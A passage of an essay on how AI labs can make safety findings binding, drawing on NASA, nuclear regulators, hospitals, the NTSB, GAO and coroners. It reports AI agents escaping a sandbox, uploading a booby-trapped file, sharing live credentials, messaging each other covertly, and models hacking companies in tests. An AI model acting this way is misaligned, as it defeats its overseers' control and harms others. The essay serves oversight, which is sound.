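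Half an hour can also be too long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so a pause might come an hour after detection. On July 11, agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC and were sharing the company's live credentials with one another by 05:04. OpenAI's new monitoring would probably have caught that attack well before then, but in an attack with less warning, the automatic shutdown would matter more than the rule that relies on people.

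The phrase "expected to pause" also doesn't specify what happens if an executive tells the responders to carry on. Until OpenAI settles the decision rights, a responder can stop a run but may not know who is allowed to overrule them.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. That is encouraging, though outsiders can't tell whether executives or the staff on duty ordered the pause.

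Giving staff at a lab the power to stop a test would achieve little if no monitoring alerted them to a problem. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs often haven't been through much safety testing and lack the safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic acknowledged in July that its Claude models were running without their usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

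### The technical authority that NASA built

In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving safety decisions about the space shuttle from the people responsible for the schedule to an independent technical authority. The authority would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

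One of the board's models was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. In the Navy's system, engineers with technical authority decide which designs are acceptable, and the programme manager chooses among those. The manager controls the budget and timetable but can't save time by accepting a design the engineers have ruled out.

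NASA set up its version in 2005 under the agency's chief engineer, who gave individual engineers authority over particular technical subjects. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, soon spread the authority through NASA's field centres and gave engineering, safety and health their own lines of appeal, all ending with the administrator. This put the engineers closer to the work than the board had envisaged, and left them less separate from the managers who ran it.

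The system was tested in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. Foam had come off the fuel tank on the previous flight, and engineers had not yet redesigned one of the areas that could shed it. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, both recommended against launching. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station, so the risk was mostly to the vehicle and the programme. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge.

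Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely. That doesn't prove Griffin right, just as earlier flights had not proved that damaged O-rings were acceptable. But he handled the disagreement far better than Challenger's managers had. As the most senior person, he knew about the objection, gave a reason that others could examine, and took responsibility in public. By the definition used for AI labs, the finding was binding, even though the launch went ahead.

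The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the technical authority made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (111/113)^22, or about 68%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so much of any improvement may have come from better engineering.

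### What a veto can cost

Executives object that a veto slows everything down, and with enough veto holders it does. If each holder wrongly blocks 5% of safe launches, independently of the others, five holders will together delay 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of safe launches. A lab that wants more scrutiny would do better to let several teams advise a single veto holder than to give each team a veto. It should also set a deadline for the veto holder to decide. If the deadline passes, the decision should go to the board, because treating silence as approval would reward anyone who could keep the veto holder busy.

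Capture is a more serious problem. A head of safety who depends on the chief executive for a budget and a bonus may learn which vetoes are welcome. Even without threats, they may come to share the launch team's view of what is normal, as NASA's managers did when they waived the constraint on the shuttle's boosters six times in a row. Separate funding helps, and so does a rule that only the board can dismiss the veto holder. But too much distance is also harmful, because a reviewer who seldom meets the engineers will hear about problems late.

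A veto may also let executives stop thinking about safety. They can say a launch must have been safe enough because the safety team didn't block it, although the team may only have lacked the evidence to object. To prevent this, the executive could write their own case for launching, including the danger that worries them most, before the veto holder decides, and both could put their names to the decision.

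These drawbacks seem acceptable for decisions that a lab can't easily reverse. Once a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A lab can usually undo a change to a chatbot's tone within a day or so, so an advisory review with good monitoring may be enough for that kind of decision.

### A written dissent that managers have to answer

Staff who disagree with a decision need a way to challenge it that doesn't depend on the person who made it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had one for decades. An employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues who had no part in the decision reviews it, and the employee can propose names for one seat. A senior manager must then issue a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

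In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that its equipment could survive an earthquake on a newly discovered fault. The plant kept running throughout the process. The panel disagreed with Peck, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed.

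The panel didn't give Peck the decision he wanted, but it may have been right about the engineering, so the outcome doesn't show that the process failed. He got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision. By contrast, the two OpenAI employees who asked for more monitoring got a reply about the release schedule from the executives they were trying to persuade.

The programme has weaknesses that a lab's version would probably share. Reviews by the agency's staff and its inspector general have found that some employees expect filing to damage their careers, or doubt that it will change anything. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers bypassed its internal programmes and petitioned it as private citizens over a power-supply flaw that affected nearly all American reactors.

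A process that takes a year is also useless for a launch two weeks away. A lab could give a panel of three, one of them chosen by the dissenter, five working days to answer. The launch would wait for the answer only if the dissent concerned severe or irreversible harm, since otherwise one persistent employee could hold up every release. The board's safety committee would receive copies, so it would learn about a refusal without relying on the executive who made it.

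### Who can overrule the chief executive

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can order the company to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024.

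At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the directors can replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. The board's or the trust's power to block a big advance in capabilities is less secure, because it rests on a voluntary policy that Anthropic often revises. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Amodei has promised not to speed up training or deployment without enough confidence in safety, and not to give in to commercial pressure. He may well mean it, but keeping the promise is up to the person the board and the trust are there to check.

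Formal power can fail when the people who hold it lack the support to make a decision last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

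A power to halt one release is easier to use than a power to dismiss a chief executive because much less is at stake. A committee can delay a model for two weeks without asking employees to choose sides. But it must hear about the problem in time, and if everything it reads comes through the chief executive's staff, it may never learn that anyone objected.

### What the law protects

Employees can also take a concern to a regulator. As of late 2026, their legal protection depends on where they work, what they do and which danger they have found.

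| Where | Who has protection | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Contractors, most other staff and lesser harms |
| New York (Labor Law section 740) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body |
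| European Union (Whistleblower Directive) | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2, 2026 | A danger that breaks no rule |

California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and only through certain routes, such as help with biological weapons. It would probably cover a tester worried about an AI that could attack power grids, but not one worried about a flattering chatbot, or Meta's child safety staff. A separate, older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

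SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The company has to give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so a report could easily reach directors after the launch it concerns.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and adds no whistleblower protection, so staff there rely on the general labour law. In Europe, an employee can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. But a researcher in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce those rights against an American employer.

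None of these laws lets an employee stop a launch. They offer a remedy to people whose employer punishes them, but a lawsuit over a dismissal can take years. California's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of SB 53, but the act gives no official the power to block a release. The European Commission, however, can restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

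### Resigning in public

In October 2026, David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and explained why in The Atlantic, which was the last route available to him as an employee. Constantin reports that he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster.

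OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It had announced much of this in August, so the resignation doesn't seem to have led to a new commitment. Robinson criticized the company's general level of care, which an executive can answer with a list of improvements, but a specific finding would require a specific reply.

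People take a resignation seriously because the person resigning makes a sacrifice, but that person can do it only once. They also lose access to the evidence, and the lab loses someone who was willing to object. They may also not be free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

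## Requiring an answer, checking the fix and measuring whether findings bind

An executive usually accepts a safety finding, somebody promises a fix, and everyone moves on to the next model without checking that the fix works. Few findings end in a veto or a resignation. Hospitals have long experience with unchecked fixes, because they have to investigate serious accidents and propose ways to prevent them.

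### Why the same accidents return

Hospitals usually investigate accidents with a root cause analysis, in which a small team interviews the people involved, works out what contributed and proposes remedies. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined all 227 analyses of the most serious accidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. An expert graded the 1,137 recommendations by how likely each was to work and to last, and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation, so a hospital could have carried out every recommendation and still changed very little.

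Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), studied 302 root cause analyses from one large teaching hospital in New York State. In 196, the team proposed no remedy because it had decided that staff had met the standard of care. The other 106 produced 499 proposed remedies. The most common were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%).

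During the eight-year study, surgical teams left an object inside a patient 25 times. The hospital analysed each case, but new ones kept appearing. After one lost sponge, the investigators decided the sponge-counting policy was "effective as written" and asked managers to re-emphasise it at staff meetings.

The remedies may have helped even though the accidents continued. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. A remedy could have halved the risk and still left one or two cases a year. To find out whether each remedy worked, the hospital would have had to compare the accident rate before and after it.

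Hospitals rarely seem to do that. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether accidents recurred. In one of the studies, local managers rated 277 completed remedies and judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. They may have been right, but few managers would report that their own hospital's remedy had failed.

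Peerally and colleagues, in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), criticized both the method and how people use it. Its name encourages investigators to look for one cause when an accident usually has several. Internal politics can shape the conclusions, and hospitals often choose weak remedies and don't check the results. Each hospital also tends to study its own accidents in isolation. Investigators may also run out of energy, and *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* notes that they spend surprisingly little of their time on recommendations.

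An AI lab could easily make the same mistakes. After the July 5 outage, OpenAI repaired the software its agents had broken into but kept giving them tasks they could not complete honestly. An investigator looking for a single cause would have been satisfied with the repair.

### Why retraining is a weak remedy

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving perfectly. The best remedy removes the hazard, the next best puts a barrier in front of it, and the least reliable warns people about it. Retraining is about as unreliable as a warning. As Kellogg and colleagues point out, many errors are slips by people who know the right procedure but are working without thinking about it, so teaching it to them again adds little. People also forget what they were taught, and trained staff leave.

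Some fixes depend less than others on people paying attention, as the response to a minor rail accident shows. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the bumping post. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the line's operator sent staff an alert reminding them to stay focused and cut the speed limit on the approach from 15 to 5 miles an hour. It also installed trackside devices that trigger the emergency brakes if a train overshoots the platform, which work even if a distracted driver forgets the alert and misses the speed limit.

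The table applies the same ranking to agents that swap messages through a shared software service, as OpenAI's did.

| Strength | Possible remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Remind on-call staff to look for agents communicating | The next responder is new, tired or has an innocent explanation |
| Medium | Add a compulsory question about communication to the alert checklist | Staff tick the box without looking |
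| Strong | Give each agent its own read-only copy of the software | Agents find another service that they share |

Training is sometimes the right remedy. If the responders of June 27 had never learned why communication between agents matters, it would have been worth spending an afternoon explaining it to them. A reminder can also serve as a stopgap while engineers build something better. Even a strong remedy might fail. The case for strong remedies rests mostly on experience in other industries, and Kellogg and colleagues found no trials that tested whether root cause analysis or its remedies work. A lab therefore has to test its strong remedies as well as its weak ones.

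### Three systems that require an answer

A lab can at least require an answer to every serious finding. Accident investigators, auditors and coroners already work under this kind of requirement, though none of them can force the recipient to act.

The NTSB sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and transport operators. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to say whether the department will adopt each one and to give reasons for any refusal, but private companies have no such duty. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, staff follow each recommendation until they close it, usually after several years.

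The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. When GAO makes a recommendation to an agency, its head must tell Congress what the agency has done about it. GAO staff then check progress at least once a year.

In England and Wales, coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk to life and the coroner thinks somebody should act, the coroner must write to a person or organisation with the power to do so. According to the Chief Coroner's Office's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), coroners should identify the concern and leave the remedy to the recipient. The recipient must reply with a timetable for action or explain why there will be none. Coroners may not chase a missing reply or ask for more detail about a vague one. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) quotes the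 Chief Coroner as saying that "coroners are judges, not regulators". Her office publishes a list of recipients who haven't replied.

The NTSB's recent rate in the table comes from its annual report, and GAO's comes from its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*. The coroners' recent rate combines figures from two law firms' articles. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* puts the number of coroners' reports in 2024 at 713, and Clyde & Co, citing the Chief Coroner's annual report, says 16 of them were still waiting for at least one reply.

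| | NTSB | GAO | Coroners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an answer | 90 days for the Transportation Secretary | 180 days for heads of agencies | 56 days for any recipient, unless extended |
| Legal force | The department must answer but may refuse | The agency must answer but may refuse | The recipient must answer but may refuse, and faces no penalty for silence |
| Recent rate | 90% of the recommendations closed in 2025 ended acceptably (113 of 125) | Agencies carried out 77% within five years (fiscal 2025) | About 98% of the reports from 2024 have had every reply |
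| What counts as closed | The recipient's reply shows that the work is complete, or the NTSB gives up | GAO finds that the agency has done the work, or that the recommendation no longer applies | Nothing, since the coroner's role ends with sending the report |

A duty to answer is most useful when the recipient rejects a recommendation. In 2019 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" in its regulations, because operators were using the vague term to claim an exemption. The FAA refused, arguing that its guidance to inspectors already dealt with the problem and that a flexible approach was safer. In 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation, classified the FAA's response as unacceptable and explained why it still disagreed. Outsiders can read both arguments and judge between them, which they can't do for any refusal inside an AI lab.

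### Why the rates can't be compared

The coroners' 98% measures letters sent, even those in which the recipient promises nothing, while GAO's 77% measures completed work. The NTSB's 90% covers only the recommendations it closed in one year, so it excludes those that recipients are still resisting. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had 197 open recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard for which it considered their response unacceptable. It had closed only 36 of its recommendations to them acceptably that year.

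Following one group of recommendations from the start shows more clearly how many succeed. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) traced the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB made between 2015 and 2019. By January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 after an acceptable response and 29 after an unacceptable one. Another 69 were still open, and the NTSB had withdrawn or dropped the other nine. The success rate is 73% if we count only the 109 that ended with an acceptable or unacceptable response, and 43% if we count all 187. Both figures are accurate, but an agency that wanted to look effective would prefer to report the first.

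These rates also depend on when they are counted. GAO's rate rose from 70% to 77% in a year, but GAO also began allowing agencies five years instead of four. Judging by its past data, the extra year alone would add about four points. The coroners' rate depends even more on timing, because the Chief Coroner's Office removes late repliers from its list of non-responders. Bevan Brittan's *Non responses to prevention of future deaths PFD reports*, using an earlier set of the office's figures, put the share of reports without a response at 15%.

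Counting partial work can also raise a rate. The GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that 77% of its recommendations on duplicated federal programmes were "fully or partially addressed", but only 72% were fully addressed. Even simple counts can vary between an agency's own publications. The NTSB's website lists 67 acceptable closures for 2025, while its annual report lists 113. According to the website, some of its totals count recommendations and others count recipients, which may explain part of the gap.

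Closing a recommendation also doesn't show that people are safer. In 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, after a part came loose because a small lock ring was missing. The NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026, after the manufacturer revised its maintenance manual and wrote to operators. These changes seem good, but they still depend on mechanics following the manual.

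### Whether having to answer makes anyone act

None of these rates proves that the duty to answer caused the action, because some recipients would have acted anyway. The NTSB reconsidered four of Roggow's 187 recommendations, typically because the recipient had finished the work in the weeks before the recommendation formally arrived. The rates also depend on what investigators choose to ask for. The NTSB tries to write recommendations that recipients can carry out, and coroners may consider whether there is any realistic prospect of action before deciding to write.

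The NTSB's own figures allow a rough comparison. In 2025 it closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 84% of them acceptably. It closed 82 to everyone else, including companies with no legal duty to answer, 94% of them acceptably. A duty to answer is clearly not the only thing that matters. The most likely explanation is that regulators get harder requests, since writing a new regulation takes longer and meets more opposition than revising a manual.

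Better evidence comes from the coroners' list of non-responders, which named 50 organisations when it first appeared in January 2025. Bolt Burdon Kemp, a law firm that represents claimants, reports that some of them replied within two months of being named, which suggests that publicity can prompt replies. But the June 2025 list still had 41 organisations, and nobody has shown that the replies made anyone safer.

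Answers can also come far too slowly for an AI lab. Roggow sorted the closed recommendations into three groups by how long they took, and the middle group took 958 to 1,766 days, or roughly two and a half to five years. A lab may replace its leading model several times in that period. Urgent recommendations can get a much faster response. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't release quickly, and the FAA did so three days later.

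### Keeping a findings log

A lab can adopt the duty to answer and add an independent test of the fix, which all three systems mostly lack. The simplest tool is a log with one entry for each finding. The example below is invented but resembles what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agents that should work alone are exchanging messages through a shared software service |
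| Owner | The head of research infrastructure |
| Severity | Serious, so the tests stop by default |
| Deadline | A reply within two working days, and a fix before the tests resume |
| Reply | Accepted |
| Reason for any refusal | None needed. A refusal would name who decided, why, and what evidence would change their mind |
| Remedy | A separate, read-only copy of the software for each agent |
| Independent retest | Another team runs 100 agents in an isolated network and searches for messages |
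| Reopen if | Agents communicate again, the service changes or a new model arrives |

The owner should be one person with the budget to fix the problem, because members of a committee can each assume that someone else is dealing with it. The testers should describe the danger, as a coroner does, and let the owner choose the remedy, because the owner usually knows the system better. They should then be allowed to say if the remedy isn't good enough, which a coroner can't do.

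If the owner doesn't reply by the deadline, the log should automatically send the finding to the owner's manager and, if the finding is serious, keep the work paused. Otherwise an owner would be better off ignoring a finding than openly refusing to act on it. Refusals should stay in the log with a date for review, and the board's safety committee should see every refusal of a serious finding.

A retest has to be large enough to detect a failed fix. Suppose 4% of attacks succeeded before the fix. If the fix did nothing, a retest of 50 attacks would still have about a 13% chance of producing no successes. It takes 74 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. The retesters should also try variations, since engineers may have blocked only the exact prompts in the original report. If they find a new way through, the entry goes back to its owner.

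If OpenAI had kept such a log in July 2026, it would have listed the rebuilt software service as "reported fixed" until someone who hadn't worked on the rebuild had watched agents try to escape from it in an isolated test. The agents escaped from the real service in less than two days, so a weekend retest might well have shown that the fix didn't hold.

If each of 40 findings a year takes a day to record and follow up and two days to retest, the log takes 120 working days of staff time, a little over half of one person's year. A lab that finds this too much could retest every serious finding and a random quarter of the rest. It should also group similar findings. Hibbert and colleagues suggested that hospitals might learn more from studying their past reports together than from repeatedly investigating similar accidents.

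### A year's findings in one table

Suppose a lab with such a log records 40 findings in a year, all of them correct as far as the testers know.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 40 | 100% |
| Answered | 36 | 90% |
| Accepted | 28 | 70% |
| Reported fixed | 18 | 45% |
| Retested by someone other than the owner | 12 | 30% |
| Held in the retest | 10 | 25% |

The lab has verified fixes for only 25% of its findings, but it could truthfully announce that it answers 90% of them, that it accepts 70%, or that 83% of the fixes it retests hold.

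The biggest loss is the ten findings that owners accepted but haven't reported fixing. More persuasive reports wouldn't help, because the owners already agree. The owners may need engineers, money or a deadline with consequences. Another six fixes are waiting for a retest. If they hold as often as the others did, five work, and the true share of working fixes is nearer 38%. That estimate would be too high if owners tend to put off retests they expect to fail.

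The eight refusals are harder to interpret, because some of them may be right. If all eight are, only 32 findings needed a remedy, and 31% of those have a verified one. But a lab that leaves refusals out of the calculation can improve its rate by refusing more. If it also refused the ten findings that it accepted and never fixed, the rate would rise to 10 out of 22, or 45%, but the models would be no safer. It is safer to report the number of refusals separately and let readers see the reasons.

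### How a good rate can hide a bad record

Once executives' bonuses or a team's reputation depend on the share of verified fixes, people will find easier ways to raise it than fixing dangerous models. The lab in the example could record 20 more findings about out-of-date documents and mislabelled charts, fix them all in a week and retest them in an afternoon. It would then have 30 verified fixes out of 60 findings, doubling its rate to 50% without solving another dangerous problem.

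Testers can do this without meaning to. A red team that has watched executives reject its last three requests for a delay may start asking for things it can get, such as a clearer warning in the user guide. This raises its acceptance rate and reduces conflict with the executives. The weak recommendations in Victoria's hospitals may have had a similar cause, since it is much easier for a hospital to agree to a training session than to redesign an operating theatre.

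GAO sets annual targets for the share of its reports that contain recommendations and the share of recommendations that agencies carry out. In principle, it could meet both most easily by recommending many minor changes, though its report shows no sign of this. GAO also estimates how much money its work saves ($62.7 billion in fiscal 2025), and trivial recommendations would add little to that figure.

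A lab has no equally convenient measure of harm avoided, but it can report serious findings separately and have someone outside the product team set their severity before anyone discusses the remedy. The log should show any later downgrade and who made it. The age of the oldest unfixed serious finding is also a useful measure, because adding easy findings doesn't change it.

### Whether any finding has changed a launch

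The log measures follow-up, but a lab could fix every small problem promptly and still never let a finding delay a release. To learn whether findings bind, a board member could ask whether any finding in the past year delayed, restricted or cancelled a launch, and who recorded the decision when executives went ahead against a finding.

Suppose a lab had 20 serious findings in a year, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a delay. The chance of no delays would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. If each finding had only a 2% chance, the chance of no delays would be about 67%. A lab with 20 serious findings and no delays should therefore doubt that its findings have much influence on its decisions.

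The calculation fails if the findings aren't independent. If all 20 concerned the same four launches, and executives in effect made one decision about each launch, the chance of seeing no delay would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. The 20% is also a guess, so the board should choose its own figure before it sees the results. A lab that tests early may fix serious problems without moving any date, so the first question includes restricted launches and should also cover safeguards the lab added because of a finding.

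The second question helps to separate these cases.

| | Executives recorded overrulings | No recorded overrulings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings changed some launches | Findings bind, with exceptions that others can check | Findings may bind, unless executives overrule some of them informally |
| Findings changed no launches | Executives always preferred to go ahead, and the board can read why | Either nothing serious came up or the findings are only advisory |

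A board should worry most about the bottom right-hand corner when the log contains serious findings, because somebody must have decided to go ahead each time without putting their name to the decision. By contrast, NASA's administrator put his name to the decision to launch Discovery in 2006 over two senior officials' objections.

OpenAI does fairly well on the first question for 2026, since it paused work on Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1. The second question is harder to answer from outside. The executives who reportedly turned down two employees' request for more monitoring gave their reasons in emails, which became public only because reporters saw them.

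More delays aren't always better, since a lab that delayed every launch might have poor tests or timid executives, and one with excellent safeguards might rarely need to delay. The two questions can help detect when findings have no effect on decisions, but not determine how much effect they should have.

### Drills with planted findings

Real emergencies are too rare to show whether a warning would get through. A lab can test this by planting a finding and tracking what happens to it, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Undercover investigators test airport security in a similar way, and ABC News reported in 2015 that they had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

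A good first drill would recreate the alert of June 27. During a hacking test, two trusted organisers would stage a port sweep in an isolated network and leave traces of agents exchanging messages. The organisers would record whether the responders notice the messages, how long they take to pause the test and whether the leaders they report to can restate the problem correctly.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and should treat every alert as real until an organiser tells them otherwise. The organisers need a way to end the exercise at once if a real incident begins. Some planted alerts should be harmless, or staff will learn to pass by escalating everything. The lab should not punish anyone for failing, because people will then put their effort into spotting drills.

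A large lab could spare the time for six drills a year, each taking perhaps half a day for a handful of people. Passing all six would not prove much by itself, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). A failed drill is more informative because it shows where the warning stopped.

Drills work much better for on-call staff than for executives, because an executive who delays an imaginary launch gives nothing up. The organisers can make a drill slightly more realistic by planting a finding about a real product and revealing the exercise only after the executive has signed an order to delay or a reason for going ahead. They would have to do this weeks before the launch, and probably with the board's consent, since a leaked fake finding could frighten customers and investors. Even then, most executives would suspect a drill the second time. The record of real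 launches is better evidence of how executives behave under pressure.

### What outsiders would need to see

OpenAI's safety reports and Anthropic's Risk Reports and policy changelog already let outsiders check what the labs found and, to some extent, what rules they were following. Neither company seems to publish how many findings its executives refused, or how many fixes were retested by someone other than the owner.

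A yearly table like the invented one above, with serious findings on separate rows, would fill much of that gap. The lab should add the number of launches that findings changed, the number of times executives overruled a finding and those executives' job titles. It should also define "fixed" and say when the definition changes, as GAO did when it lengthened its period to five years.

Labs can reasonably object that publishing a full log would help attackers. Coroners' reports raise a similar problem because they can describe ways to die, so the Chief Coroner's Office usually removes details such as the names of novel substances and the locations of suicide spots before publishing them. A lab could likewise publish that it had refused a serious finding about hacking, and why, without describing the attack.

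Published totals are accurate only if the log behind them is, so an outside auditor should check a sample of its entries. If four of 40 entries are false, an auditor who examines ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. The auditor must be free to choose the sample, unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who worked within limits that OpenAI had set.

Checking the log can't reveal findings that nobody entered, so the auditor should also pick some old monitoring alerts and testers' messages and see whether each one reached the log. An auditor who had done this at OpenAI in June 2026 might have come across what a team noticed in late May, while there was still time to act on it.
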